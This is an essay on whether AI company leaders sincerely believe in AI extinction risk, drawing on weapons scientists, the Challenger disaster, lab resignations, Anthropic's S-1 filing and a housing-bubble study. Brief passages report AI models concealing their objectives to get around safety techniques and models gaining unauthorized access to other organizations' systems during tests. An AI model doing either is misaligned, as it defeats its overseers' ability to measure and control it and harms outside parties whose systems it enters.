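After the war, working on nuclear weapons became a career. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson began studying weapons scientists in 1984 and published his findings in *Nuclear Rites* in 1996, according to *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists* (Dreifus, 2002). He started out as a peace activist, then found that he liked a scientist he had debated from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997) reports that he spent two and a half years doing research at the laboratory.

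He was surprised to find that the scientists did not fear the weapons they created, that three-quarters of them were active Christians, and that more than he expected were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War (MIT News). They thought of their work as deterrence. They reasoned that nobody would dare attack a country that was sure to retaliate with nuclear weapons, so making a warhead more reliable made war less likely.

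New employees absorbed this argument emotionally as well as intellectually. In a passage quoted by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organization, Gusterson writes that the laboratory shapes its scientists' beliefs and vocabularies and also "their fears, their joys, and their excitements". A designer who has been through this process says the weapons keep the peace and feels calm about them, unlike Schwitzgebel's Juliet, whose quick reactions contradict her stated view.

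Gusterson thinks that this was conviction. The University of California Press summary of his book describes many of the scientists as "deeply convinced of the morality of their work". Local churches attacked the laboratory in the 1980s, which made some of its Christian scientists suffer greatly. A physicist who only wanted an excuse for a good salary could have looked for a job that his church approved of. These men also didn't obviously need what Lifton called a "nuclear-weapons self", since they defended the same work in the laboratory and in church.

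Gusterson also quotes less favorable accounts. Donald King, an administrator who quit the laboratory and joined the antinuclear movement, thought that most employees had taken the job because they needed work and the pay was good, and had never thought much about its morality. Debra Rosenthal, who wrote about scientists at two laboratories in New Mexico, said that ethics was "never a topic of conversation" and called their justifications platitudes. But people seldom discuss what everyone around them takes for granted, and King's decision to leave gave him a reason to believe that those who stayed had not thought hard. The favorable and unfavorable accounts may each be true of different employees.

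The Livermore scientists are the clearest case of builders who acted on the beliefs they professed, but that doesn't make those beliefs sound. Many of them seem to have become confident in deterrence after taking the job, like the debaters who came to believe in the side they had drawn. Others may have believed in deterrence first and chosen Livermore because of it. Gusterson's evidence that the laboratory shaped its recruits favors the first explanation, but he couldn't rule out the second because physicists weren't assigned to Livermore at random.

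### One in 100, or one in 100,000

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman, who had worked at Los Alamos, served on the commission that investigated. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. If the managers were right, he pointed out, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

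The estimates for failure of the main engines alone varied just as widely:

| Who made the estimate | Chance that the engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| NASA engineers at the Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The manufacturer's engineers were more than 30 times as optimistic as NASA's, so the split was not simply between engineers and managers. Pride in their product could explain their optimism, though they also knew the product best.

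Feynman made his own rough estimate. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously about 16 times, 13 of them in the first half of that time. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each of a shuttle's three engines ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so a single engine would have at least one surprise in 500 flights. For the solid rockets, he cited a safety officer who had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier launches, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that with great care NASA might get below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials answered that those rockets had carried no crew, and that because the shuttle did, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman asked whether this meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

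The shuttle's first 24 flights all came back, but that record could not have settled whether the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 or the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 was closer. The chance of 24 safe returns was 0.99²⁴, or 79 percent, if the risk was 1 in 100, and almost 100 percent if it was 1 in 100,000. Someone who had initially considered the two figures equally likely should then have put the probability of the managers' figure at 1/(1 + 0.79), or only 56 percent. The loss of Challenger on the 25th flight should have made her almost certain that the engineers were closer. By the time NASA retired the shuttles in 2011, it had lost 2 of 135 flights, about 1 in 68.

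Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure without choosing between them. They may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's perfection to keep its funding. That would be strategic talk, but it would play the danger down, whereas critics accuse AI leaders of playing it up. Or the managers may have sincerely believed the figure, which Feynman thought would show "an almost incredible lack of communication" with their own engineers. NASA's decision to put a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe, on the flight partly to promote the agency suggests they were sincere. Managers who privately expected to lose one shuttle in a hundred would have been risking the agency's reputation as well as her life.

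### How a warning became normal

The shuttle's two boosters were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F. Thiokol's managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle launched at 36°F, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts.

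In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded from interviews and an archive of more than 200,000 documents that the disaster was a mistake and that nobody had broken the rules. NASA was short of money and earned some by launching commercial satellites, so it needed frequent flights. Many people concluded that its managers had weighed the schedule against the danger and knowingly gambled with the crew's lives, ignoring the engineers and breaking the rules by keeping the argument from their superiors. Vaughan had expected to find this too when she began her research.

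She calls what happened the normalization of deviance. When a booster came back damaged in a way its designers had not predicted, the engineers and managers responsible for it first treated the damage as an increased risk. They ran tests, found a local cause, fixed it and officially classed the risk as acceptable. Most flights then came back without such damage. When it recurred, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted, so the limit of what they would accept moved a little further each time, without any single step looking reckless.

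Feynman describes one of these steps. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a third of the depth at which the seal would fail, and officials said this left "a safety factor of three." Engineers use that term for a bridge that can carry three times its expected load without damage. If the ordinary load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was never supposed to crack. The rules for the engines' turbine blades also loosened. NASA first let an engine part run for half as long as two test samples had survived. It later let blades run up to the running time at which inspectors had first found cracks, and some people then argued that only a broken blade counted as a failure.

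What Vaughan calls structural secrecy kept senior officials from correcting the group. The shuttle had 60 million parts, and these officials depended on short briefings from the people who worked on each one. Nobody had to bar them from learning more, as Groves would have. The night before the launch, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the cold by telephone. Thiokol's staff went off the line, and its managers came back and recommended launching. The others didn't know that Thiokol's engineers still objected, and the engineers didn't know that people at the other two sites had been expecting to stop the launch.

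Vaughan's account is better supported than the story of a deliberate gamble. She went looking for misconduct and changed her mind, and she had records written at the time. She cites Ford Motor Company papers in which executives weighed the cost of redesigning the Pinto against the deaths they expected without a redesign, and she found nothing like that at NASA. But staff had to declare every part an acceptable risk before a launch, so the forms would look much the same whether the people who signed them were confident or frightened. One engineer on the call feared a catastrophe but said nothing because he thought it was not his place. McDonald, Thiokol's senior man at the launch site, kept opposing the launch and was the one who told the commission about the call, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. The managers knew that engineers were worried, even if they themselves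 did not think the shuttle would be lost.

Vaughan also allows for motive. She thinks schedule pressure affected engineers and managers alike before they began to reason. On the call, NASA's managers found real errors in Thiokol's charts, but they were harsher than usual in challenging its recommendation to delay. This fits motivated reasoning, in which people check evidence more closely when they dislike its conclusion. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after foam from its fuel tank struck a wing. Vaughan, who had studied the Challenger records as an outsider, took part in the official investigation this time. She recalls a woman at a NASA lunch afterward who wept and said, "I can't believe we did this again."

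### Low estimates and high ones

Shuttle managers said the risk was very low and acted accordingly. If they were sincere, their professed and operative beliefs matched, and both were wrong. AI leaders say the risk is high, so the Challenger case can't directly explain why they carry on. If normalization had shaped their overall estimates, we would expect them to sound calmer after each harmless release, but Amodei's warnings became more urgent in 2026. Normalization could still affect narrower judgments, such as whether a strange test result is a reason to delay the next model. A leader could keep putting the risk at 20 percent while her staff accepted a slightly worse result each time.

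The scientists at Los Alamos are closer to AI leaders in one way, because they knew they were making something terrible. Before the Trinity test, some of them speculated that it might ignite the atmosphere and end the world, and young technicians were horrified to overhear Fermi taking bets on whether it would incinerate New Mexico. But Hans Bethe and other physicists had calculated that the atmosphere would not ignite, and the scientists trusted the calculation and went ahead believing that the chance of killing everyone was close to zero. Some AI leaders go ahead even though they put the chance of killing everyone, or of something nearly as bad, at 10 percent or more.

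## What AI leaders say in private and what their acts have cost them

Diane Vaughan could use a large archive of records written at the time to work out what NASA's managers believed. Outsiders studying AI leaders, who are still in their jobs, have only colleagues' accounts, some old emails that came out in a lawsuit, a securities filing, and a public record of what the leaders have supported, opposed and given up.

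### A resignation and two replies

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views within two days. Fortune (2026) pointed out that more senior people had given a similar warning at least four times since 2023.

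Coxon also wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it may wipe out humanity by the end of the decade, and he denied that this was a marketing stunt. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes him as saying that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he hears the same people "express fear privately".

Coxon describes leaders who try to sound less frightened in public than they are. An executive who doesn't want customers to think she is a crank has an obvious reason to do that. If he is right, his account is evidence against the strategic-talk view, which predicts that leaders will sound calmer in private.

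Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct, and in the same reply gave his estimate of a more than 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" do so. He kept his job after saying this. The admission about alignment is harder to explain as marketing than the percentage, because Anthropic sells itself as the careful company, and its own expert was saying that the most important part of the work was behind.

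Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to oversee AI, then posted a thread in a personal capacity. He said developers carry on because of commercial incentives and a belief that they are racing against less responsible companies. He wrote that nobody can robustly align AI systems, and that the plan, "insofar as there is a plan", is to make models good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's models. He added that many staff "desperately want to slow down", and that he stays because he hopes his research will make extinction less likely.

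On the reasoned-choice view, we would expect belief in a race against worse rivals, and the motivated-estimate view explains why commercial incentives might make that belief attractive. Marks doesn't say which explanation matters more. People usually can't tell when their interests have biased their judgment, so an honest insider may be unable to settle the question.

The pattern he describes, in which more senior employees are more concerned, may be a result of who joined Anthropic early. Its founders were worried about safety when they left OpenAI, and they probably hired people who agreed with them. Those early employees are more likely to be senior now, and many would have been worried when they arrived. Later recruits had other reasons to join, since Anthropic had become one of the fastest-growing companies in history. If so, the pattern doesn't show that senior staff have seen something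 frightening that juniors haven't. It still counts against the view that the people at the top invented the danger.

Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", as quoted by Calcalist. He said people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would be as responsible, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

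The comment on OpenAI comes closest in the exchange to testimony for compartmentalization, and it resembles Bengio's description of understanding an argument without digesting it. But people can also fail to internalize a danger because they never believed in it. Coxon didn't say which of these he meant, or whether he was talking about executives or engineers. He had already left OpenAI for Anthropic, so he may have thought less of OpenAI, but he still owned OpenAI equity, which gave him a financial reason to speak well of it.

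His evidence is thin. Forlini complained that he shared no emails, screenshots or specific examples of leaders ignoring a warning, and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News told her that his account revealed no private information about the companies' practices. To judge whether the leaders are sincere, readers would need to know who expressed fear, to whom and when. Axios' editors give him some support. They say they have talked for months with dozens of people inside the companies, who have sounded "increasingly spooked", though a conversation with a reporter isn't very private. Hubinger and Marks, who both have jobs to lose, confirmed the belief under their own names, but they can vouch for themselves much better than for their chief executive.

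### Emails from before OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public some emails that its founders wrote before the company had anything to sell. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then running the startup investor Y Combinator, told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". He promised that the project would comply with and aggressively support all regulation.

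Only someone who thinks AI might be dangerous would wonder about stopping it, so the email is consistent with the warning he had published that February. It also shows that he used the argument from inevitability to justify starting the company, so he didn't invent the argument later as a defense.

In another email that June, he told Musk that safety should be "a first-class requirement". He also proposed that researchers' financial rewards should not depend on what they built, which he thought would remove some of the conflict of interest. He had recognized the problem described by the motivated-estimate view before it could affect him. OpenAI later gave its employees a stake in the company.

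Musk sounds more frightened in his own emails. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if the company won. He dreaded a particular rival's victory, which fits Tyler Cowen's picture of leaders who each think the others can't be trusted. It also suggests that the distrust came before most of the money.

Private papers can also show that leaders don't quite believe their public line. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote to Musk and others that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruiting, and Musk agreed. Outsiders had thought OpenAI was open on principle. An email in which the founders treated the danger of AI the same way, as a useful thing to say, would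 be excellent evidence for the strategic-talk view, but the emails from Altman and Musk are evidence against it.

These emails have their own bias, however. Altman was writing to Musk, a very rich man who had already warned the public about AI and whose support he wanted, so his email was a kind of sales pitch too. Lawyers for Musk and OpenAI chose the emails that would help them in a dispute about the company's duties as a nonprofit, and they had no reason to look for the ones that best show what anyone feared. And an email from 2015 doesn't show what Altman believes after ten years of running the company.

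### Who gave up what

Coxon told Axios, in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months. Employees receive their first shares after six, so he left without any. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. The company was then preparing an offering that might value it at nearly $2 trillion. But he kept his equity in OpenAI, which was reportedly aiming for a valuation of more than $1 trillion.

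If the warnings are a sales pitch, as the strategic-talk view holds, it is hard to explain why someone would give up shares to repeat them. But the sacrifice doesn't show that Coxon thinks extinction is more likely than Hubinger does. Suppose both put it at 10 percent. A person with a 90 percent chance of living to spend the money would still value the shares at about 90 percent of their price, so fear for her own future gives her hardly any reason to forfeit them. People forfeit shares because they think the work is wrong, or because they want others to believe them. Coxon and Hubinger may agree about the danger but disagree about whether staying helps.

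The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reads the exchange as evidence of "not hypocrisy but a trap" in which everyone sees the risk and nobody thinks they can stop alone. That is the reasoned-choice view, and Coxon accepts part of it. He told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. But he also said there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help justify pushing ahead. If he is right, the bias is in judgments about rivals, where we should expect it on the motivated-estimate view.

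Axios notes that several other researchers, particularly from Google, resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with their shares already in hand. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, believing this would cost him equity that made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI then dropped the threat and he kept the equity, but he didn't know that would happen, so his refusal is as good evidence of conviction as if he had lost the equity. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI soon afterward, complaining that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", but he then went to work for Anthropic, so he evidently thought it matters who builds AI.

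Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned with a letter about a world "in peril". Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* describes the letter as full of poetry, and it is hard to count it as evidence for any of the four views.

People who leave are not typical of the staff. If 1 percent of a company's 4,000 employees thought its leaders were reckless, and four of those 40 people resigned publicly each year, newspaper readers would see a steady stream of defections even though 99 percent of the staff had no such complaint. Those who stay are also self-selected, and most of them never say in public what they think.

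None of these people ran a company. The clearest financial sacrifice by leaders is the pledge Amodei described in *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he and his co-founders promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. A pledge costs nothing until someone pays it, and even then a founder could remain very rich. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June, so a founder who owned 1 percent and gave away 80 percent of that stake would keep $1.93 billion. Still, a person who plans to give away most of her money has less reason to deceive herself in order to get it.

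Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that a special class of shares will let the founders largely run the company indefinitely. If they are tempted by the chance to decide how the most important technology in history turns out, the pledge does not reduce that temptation.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public, became public on 26 October 2026. Investors can sue over false or misleading statements in an S-1, so Anthropic has less freedom in what it says there than Amodei has when he talks about extinction in an interview.

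ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the filing's main passage on extinction in full. In it, Anthropic says that people "within our organization" and outside it have raised concerns that, without proper safeguards, sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but the sentence gives no probability.

Elsewhere Anthropic says that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. It says the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". It also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).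 *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. Anthropic said it had found no sign that they were pursuing goals beyond the tasks it had given them.

The length of the warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing struck many reporters, but it is a poor measure of how much the company's leaders fear AI. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the warnings fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, while those of SpaceX, which owns xAI, fill 38 of more than 250. But Mills counts 69,800 words of risk factors for Anthropic and 50,400 for Quantinuum, a maker of quantum computers, which are not generally seen as a threat to humanity. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's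 IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly list a sprawling set of risks.

The threat of a lawsuit also mostly encourages companies to list more risks. Investors may sue over a danger the company left out, but are unlikely to sue because it listed a disaster that never came. A cautious lawyer would probably include extinction even if the chance were only one in a thousand, so the filing is weak support for Amodei's 25 percent. It is somewhat better evidence against the strategic-talk view, because if everyone at Anthropic privately thought the danger was invented, it would be false to tell investors that people inside the company had raised concerns about it.

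Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, objects that it downplays the danger. He points out that it mentions extinction only briefly and in the passive voice, and he thinks the company also understated how much it would sacrifice for safety because it wanted to sound as normal as possible. The filing's statement that others have raised concerns is milder than the 25 percent that Amodei gave on stage. This is the kind of softening that Coxon described, in a document written for potential investors.

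A more innocent possibility is that the filing's odd wording reflects how securities lawyers write more than what Amodei believes. Before the filing came out, The State of AI observed that securities law assumes the worst outcome is financial. Lawyers have no settled way to tell shareholders that they might all die, so the company was likely to describe the danger in familiar terms. Much of the filing does read like that, with one possible disaster after another that "could adversely affect our business".

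According to Mowshowitz, the business plan Anthropic described to investors centers on "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Yet Amodei has cited the speed at which AI is improving itself as a reason to slow down. Anthropic also told investors that it will accept outside evaluators but won't slow down on its own, which matches what Amodei had said in public the month before.

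The company put the danger and its plan to close the loop in the same filing, and gave investors the same reason for continuing that it gives everyone else. A defender of the compartment view might still see the work of two departments, one frightened and one ambitious. But a leader who had made a reasoned choice would also tell different audiences the same thing. This consistency doesn't show that the reason is a good one, and abandoning the plan becomes more expensive once shareholders have invested in it.

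### Calls to slow down

In June 2026, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. Bloomberg noted that the company had filed confidentially for its share offering a few days earlier. Amodei also called that month for mandatory tests and government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

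On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei signed the statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted to be able to pause later but did not want a pause now (statement and comment both reported in Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

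Signing such a letter requires little sacrifice, but the worry isn't one company's branding, since people at four competitors shared it. Leaders at the same company can also take different positions, which makes it risky to treat one leader's view as the company's. Meta's chief scientist signed in July, and in September Mark Zuckerberg declined to back a slower pace.

The companies' conduct that summer was mixed. After their models broke into other organizations' systems, OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated, according to Nolan's report on Coxon. But Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, says they paused some evaluations, which would have been a much smaller sacrifice. On 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model. Nine days later Pachocki wrote that racing toward AI that improves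 itself was risky. He favored binding rules for every company and voluntary steps to slow down.

If the reasoned-choice view is right, we would expect Pachocki to want binding rules. The voluntary steps are harder to reconcile with the new training run, because OpenAI could have taken one by delaying that run. But Pachocki doesn't run OpenAI alone, and he has also argued that researchers need more powerful AI to make later systems safe.

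A joint slowdown might also break the law, since antitrust rules generally forbid competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request a ruse. Altman said that safety work need not wait for a waiver, according to the Associated Press. The AP also reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down was itself an illegal agreement.

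So the legal risk was real, but a company that wanted to limit competition for profit would ask for the same waiver. The terms a company would accept are better evidence of its motives. A leader who wants only to discuss safety should be happy to have government lawyers in the room and a ban on any mention of prices or customers.

### When there was a bill to support

An AI leader gives up nothing by calling for regulation until someone drafts a law. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made the developers of the largest models write safety plans and let the state sue them for serious harm. It would have bound every big American competitor at once, so a leader who kept building AI only because others would not stop had a reason to support it.

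OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should make the rules. Anthropic first asked for changes that would have removed the state's power to act before any harm occurred, then told the governor that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill, though it would have covered xAI, but the governor vetoed it.

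Musk's support is the best piece of evidence here that a leader would accept a limit on his own company. OpenAI's opposition is hard to reconcile with Altman's promise in 2015 to support all regulation aggressively. Altman may still have believed in the danger, since he had asked Congress in 2023 for a federal agency to license powerful models, and a person can sincerely prefer one national law to fifty state ones. But Congress hadn't passed a national law, so in practice OpenAI was choosing no law over the proposed one.

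Anthropic has drawn harsher criticism because it promises more. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses it of opposing independent agencies, whistleblower protections and mandatory safety plans while claiming to favor strong oversight. The post concludes that Anthropic's real mission is commercial and strategic. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a company may object to a clause that is badly drafted, and lobbyists and lawyers often settle such positions without consulting the chief executive about extinction risk. If the objections would nearly always weaken the rules, as the post alleges, that is stronger evidence, since someone who feared the technology and was only correcting bad drafting should sometimes find a rule too weak. Amodei did say in June 2026 that the president's executive order on AI should go further.

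### A promise that changed before it came due

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and promised stricter protections as its models became more dangerous. The forum post claims that Anthropic has since dropped commitments to plan for pauses and to define each new level before training models at the one below it. The post also says that Anthropic weakened its promise to protect ASL-3 models against theft by insiders, and that the company never openly admitted weakening the policy.

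Anthropic's change on insiders is the clearest case of a company revising a promise shortly before having to keep it. Anthropic made the change in May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. In February 2026, according to The Next Web, it also abandoned a commitment that had applied regardless of what its rivals did.

On the motivated-estimate view, we should expect this timing. A strict rule is easy to accept while the threshold is years away, but when it is about to delay a product, people start to notice reasons why it was too strict. NASA loosened its rules for turbine blades in much the same way once blades began to crack. But honest people also learn most about a rule when they first have to apply it. Anthropic's security staff may have discovered that stopping a determined insider would take years and protect the public very little.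 We can tell the two explanations apart by looking at all the revisions, because honest learning should produce some that make the policy stricter at an inconvenient moment.

Other companies have also kept their safety commitments flexible. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It has also pledged to pause development if a model reaches the risk level it calls "critical". At the end of July 2026, Nolan reported that several outside experts thought the models that broke into Hugging Face that month might have reached that level. OpenAI had not confirmed this, but it did deactivate and encrypt the research prototype involved.

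OpenAI's clause and the commitment Anthropic dropped both concern what a company should do when its rivals are less careful. Leaders who believe stopping alone would not help have good reason to avoid promising to do so. They also have good reason to publish the estimate behind that belief, because their safety policies now depend on it.

### How they explain themselves

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei says he entered AI in 2014 hoping to speed up medicine and soon faced the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He concluded that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He rejects the idea that building it is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

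If that is how he thinks, the compartment view is wrong about him, at least on the main decision. Someone who has asked himself for years whether he should do the work has connected it with the danger. He may still fail to think of the danger when he approves a schedule. His answer gives a reason to build carefully, but it leaves out that a careful company can still make other companies hurry. He also wrote it as the head of a company that was selling shares to the public that month.

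Geoffrey Hinton has less to gain, since he left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. He told The New York Times at the time that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that if he hadn't done the work, somebody else would have. By calling this argument an excuse, he admitted that it may be more comforting than sound.

He has since put it differently. At a press conference in Stockholm in December 2024, before he received his Nobel Prize, he said he had no guilty regret, meaning regret for doing something he knew at the time was wrong. He said he would do the same again in the same circumstances, though he wished he had thought about safety earlier (CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024)). A year later he said he had expected AI to be mainly good and "wasn't very aware of the risks" (TMTPost's *Hinton Says He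 Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt* (2025)).

A conversation from 2015 makes that last claim doubtful, at least for the later part of his career. Raffi Khatchadourian, who was profiling the philosopher Nick Bostrom for The New Yorker, heard Hinton say that governments would use AI to terrorize people and that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

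Hinton was then working at Google and had already done most of the research that made him famous. He didn't expect machines to reach human intelligence before 2070, so like Bengio he could take comfort in thinking the danger was distant. Even so, he had considered the danger and had a reply ready when someone raised it, so he doesn't seem to have kept it separate from his work. Instead of arguing that others would do the work anyway, he said he wanted to know the answer. In this he resembles Oppenheimer's colleagues at Los Alamos, or Katja Grace's decision-maker, who cares about humanity but cares more about something else. Without Khatchadourian's notes, we would have only the milder version that Hinton remembered later.

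Hinton also told TMTPost that if he had never existed, AI might have arrived "a week or two" later. This is probably too modest, since he said in his Nobel lecture that his group's methods helped convince researchers that deep neural networks could work, when they had thought they never would. But he was one of many people who built the field over decades. A company that is one of three or four leading the field, and that trains its next model with billions of dollars of its investors' money, can much less plausibly claim that its absence would make no difference.

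## How a split could be detected

AI leaders' public conduct is hard to interpret because their jobs give them reasons for almost all of it. Economists had the same difficulty with bankers after the 2008 financial crisis. Many people thought the bankers who turned home loans into securities had known that house prices would crash but kept selling the securities for the bonuses. Others thought the bankers had believed in the boom. Their work couldn't settle the question, because they would have sold the securities in either case. So Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, looked at what the bankers did with their own homes.

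### Four hundred bankers and their houses

A manager's job gave him no reason to overpay for his own house, and he had a lot to lose if its value fell by a third. The managers in the study paid about $760,000 for a home on average, and those whose mortgage applications the researchers could find had reported an average income of $350,000. Cheng and colleagues call their method a "revealed belief" approach. They consider home purchases better evidence of belief than shares in a person's own company, which people may keep out of loyalty. Managers who bought homes in 2005 also weren't trying to impress researchers who would look up the deeds in 2011.

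The researchers used public records to trace the homes of 400 midlevel managers who had registered for the securitization industry's largest conference, in Las Vegas in early 2006. The managers bought and sold mortgage securities and had to understand what the securities were worth, so they were well placed to see trouble coming.

For comparison, the researchers traced 400 equity analysts who covered large companies other than homebuilders, and 400 lawyers of similar age and location who didn't specialize in real estate. The analysts worked for similar firms and also earned more during the boom, so they help show whether the managers bought houses just because they had more money.

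Cheng and colleagues reasoned that managers who foresaw the crash would have shown it in at least one of four ways. They would have sold homes before prices fell, or at least avoided buying second homes and moving to more expensive ones. Their home purchases and sales would have turned out better than other people's. They would also have bought cheaper homes relative to their incomes, knowing that their big bonuses couldn't last.

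| | Securitization managers | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold without a replacement, 2004–2006, per 100 homeowners | 9 | 13 | 11 |
| Second homes bought, or moves to a costlier home, 2004–2006, per 100 homeowners | 29 | 22 | 20 |
| Return lost by trading homes, 2000–2010 | 3.8 points | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| Home price as a multiple of income, 2000–2003 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
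| Home price as a multiple of income, 2004–2006 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

The first two rows add together the rates for the three years. The third compares what people earned with what they would have earned by keeping the homes they owned at the start of 2000.

The managers showed no foresight on any of the four tests. They were no quicker to sell than the other groups, and they bought more. The gap was widest in 2005, when they made 12 of these purchases per 100 homeowners, against 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. After the researchers adjusted for age and for who already owned several homes, that year's difference from the analysts was unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference from the lawyers could have been. The managers' adjusted shortfall from trading was 2.7 points against the analysts, which is unlikely to be due to chance, and 1.8 points against the lawyers, which could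 be.

Some of the people who should have known the most did worst in their home trading. Managers who sold mortgage securities did 6 points worse than managers who bought them. Managers at firms whose shares did badly in the crisis, such as Lehman Brothers and Countrywide, did worse than managers at firms that came through it well.

Critics suspected the bankers of hiding a fear, but they suspect AI leaders of claiming one they don't have. The method could test either suspicion if we could find a choice that reveals an AI leader's beliefs as well as the choice of a house reveals a banker's.

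### Objections to the study

Cheng and colleagues had property deeds but not brokerage records, so they could not rule out that a manager who bought a house also bet against the housing market. They reply that such bets were notoriously hard to make.

Griffin (2020) argues in *Ten Years of Evidence* that fraud was central to the crisis, and he thinks the study can't show what people at the major banks believed. Most of the managers were not senior in the mortgage business. Someone with a huge income might also enjoy a bigger house while prices rose and plan to bet against housing later, or he might think his own region was safe. Griffin discloses that he owns a company in litigation with banks over mortgage fraud.

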